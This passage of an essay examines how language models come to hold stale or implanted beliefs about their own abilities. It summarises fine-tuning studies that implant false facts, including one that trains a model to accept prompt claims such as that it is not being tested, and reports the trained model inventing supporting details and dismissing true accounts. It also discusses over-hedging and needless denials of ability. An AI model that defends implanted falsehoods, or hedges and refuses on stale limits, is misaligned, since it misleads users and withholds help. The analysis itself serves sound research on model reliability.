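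Only the documents produced beliefs that held up when challenged. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This instruction greatly weakened beliefs from a prompt but only slightly weakened those from documents. The implanted beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

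The claim "This assistant can search the web" contradicts some old text but not basic knowledge, so it should be fairly easy to implant. However, the paper's examples are about topics such as baking, golf and gravity, so applying the result to a model's beliefs about itself is an inference. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one account. A developer that trains a model on many copies of one help page may therefore get a model that can recite the page but doesn't use the feature.

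Firm beliefs are a disadvantage once the fact changes. OpenAI withdrew canvas from its GPT-5.5 models while they were in service. If it had implanted the belief that canvas was available as firmly as these false facts, a general warning in the prompt that training may be out of date might not have corrected it. A direct statement that canvas is gone might work better, but the warning that Slocum and colleagues used didn't name the false fact, so their result doesn't show whether it would.

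Training on documents can have side effects too. Sutradhar and Roger reported in November 2026 that models trained on a single false fact in their tests became worse at telling real things from invented ones. True documents about a product might do less damage.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic also uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) in training. The document is mainly about values, but parts of it bear directly on stale self-knowledge. It counts models' "limited knowledge of themselves" among the causes of most foreseeable unsafe behavior.

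Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (online edition) that Claude is distinct from all the earlier ideas of AI in its training data and doesn't have to see itself through them. It adds that this data is "unlikely to reflect the kind of entity each new Claude model is". This is close to a general warning against stale self-knowledge, although the passage is about identity and character more than skills.

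The document describes Claude's abilities in broad terms. For example, it calls Claude "highly capable" and says that Claude "can lack persistent memory". The word "can" keeps the second statement true whether or not a particular app saves notes between conversations.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. This alone doesn't prevent stale denials, because a model that is certain it can't browse the web would be expressing its real confidence when it says so. The same passage calls for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and the age of a belief is evidence about whether it still holds. But a model would have to make that connection, or the developer would have to train it to.

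Elsewhere in the document, Claude is asked to try to predict its own behavior accurately. The fine-tuning results above suggest that stating this goal will have little effect without measurements of that behavior.

Claude helps turn the constitution into data that Anthropic can use to train later versions. According to Anthropic's announcement of the document, this data includes material that helps Claude learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The same process could produce examples about abilities, such as conversations in which Claude looks for a tool before declining a request. But an existing model would be writing about a future one, so its outdated assumptions could end up in the examples unless someone checks them.

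### Specific facts or a general habit

A developer can train a model on specific facts about itself, or train it to check the context and treat the limits it remembers as out of date.

Specific facts trained into a model are easy to test, and the model has them even when another company's app gives it no system prompt. Some, such as the model's name, its maker and its knowledge cutoff, never expire for a given set of weights, but facts about products do. If a developer trains in 20 facts about features, and each month 5% of the facts that are still correct go out of date, only about 11 will be correct after a year. Correcting the other nine in the weights would take another training run.

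Further training can teach a model to doubt what it previously learned about its own limits and to check it against current information. This habit stays useful when the product changes, but the model may learn to doubt without learning to check. Many old limits still hold, so a model that has learned to treat them as probably wrong will claim abilities it lacks, while one that has learned only that it can't be sure will hedge.

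Suppose a model remembers 100 limits, of which 40 have ended and 60 still hold. Suppose also that a check of its tools or current documentation gives the right answer for 80 of them and no answer for the rest:

| What the model does | Correct answers | False denials | False claims | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every old limit | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes every limit has ended | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
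| Hedges every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks, and hedges if it finds nothing | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Almost all the benefit comes from checking. In this example, doubt without a check makes the model less accurate, or useless. If a check finds nothing, the model could still give the old limit with its date, as in "Assistants couldn't do this when my training data was collected, but that may have changed." This tells the user more than "I'm not sure". For a limit on performance, the model might have to check by attempting the task.

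The best evidence that a general habit is trainable comes from research with a different aim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would believe anything a tester put in its prompt, for example that it wasn't being tested. They generated about ten thousand false facts and several hundred documents for each, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write each document after seeing its fact in a special tag. Afterward they put new facts in the tag and counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

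On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. So one training run can teach a model to use facts it has never seen before, and more varied examples make it do so more reliably. The developer could then update the facts by editing the prompt.

The 9% figure understates how well the original model did for this purpose. When it accepted a fact in the prompt, its answer almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted that as failure, but "according to my instructions, I can search the web" is a good answer from an assistant. Even the trained model attributed facts to the prompt more often when they concerned events after its knowledge cutoff, as most facts about a new product do. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and success was lower on false facts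 from two public datasets.

The experiment also demonstrates the risk of false claims. Given a false fact, the trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's intermediate activity. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words appeared in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one. If an assistant had this habit and its prompt still listed a withdrawn feature, it might defend the feature against a user who knew it was gone, and its own knowledge might not prevent the mistake.

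However, when a user insisted that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model abandoned its claim about the feature more often than models trained on one fact each. This would help when the prompt is out of date, but it would hurt when the prompt is right and the user is wrong.

There is less evidence on hedging. Anthropic's constitution warns against "hedge-everything" help and reports that training even narrow behavior often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help, which could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same logic, a rule to doubt every remembered limit might make a model less sure of itself in general. Anthropic describes the claim about broad effects as its current understanding and gives no measurements in that document. It prefers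 to explain the reasons for a behavior, which here would mean teaching the model why old limits expire and which ones don't.

Sutradhar and Roger included true facts in their training mix so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and irrelevant facts so that the model would learn to leave them out of its answers. As a similar precaution, a developer training the checking habit could use the same request, such as "What's the weather in Paris?", with a working weather tool, with no tool, and with a tool that returns an error. The model should call the tool in the first case, say that no live information is available in the second, and report the failure in the third. A model that always claims the ability, always denies it or always hedges would get at least two of the three wrong.
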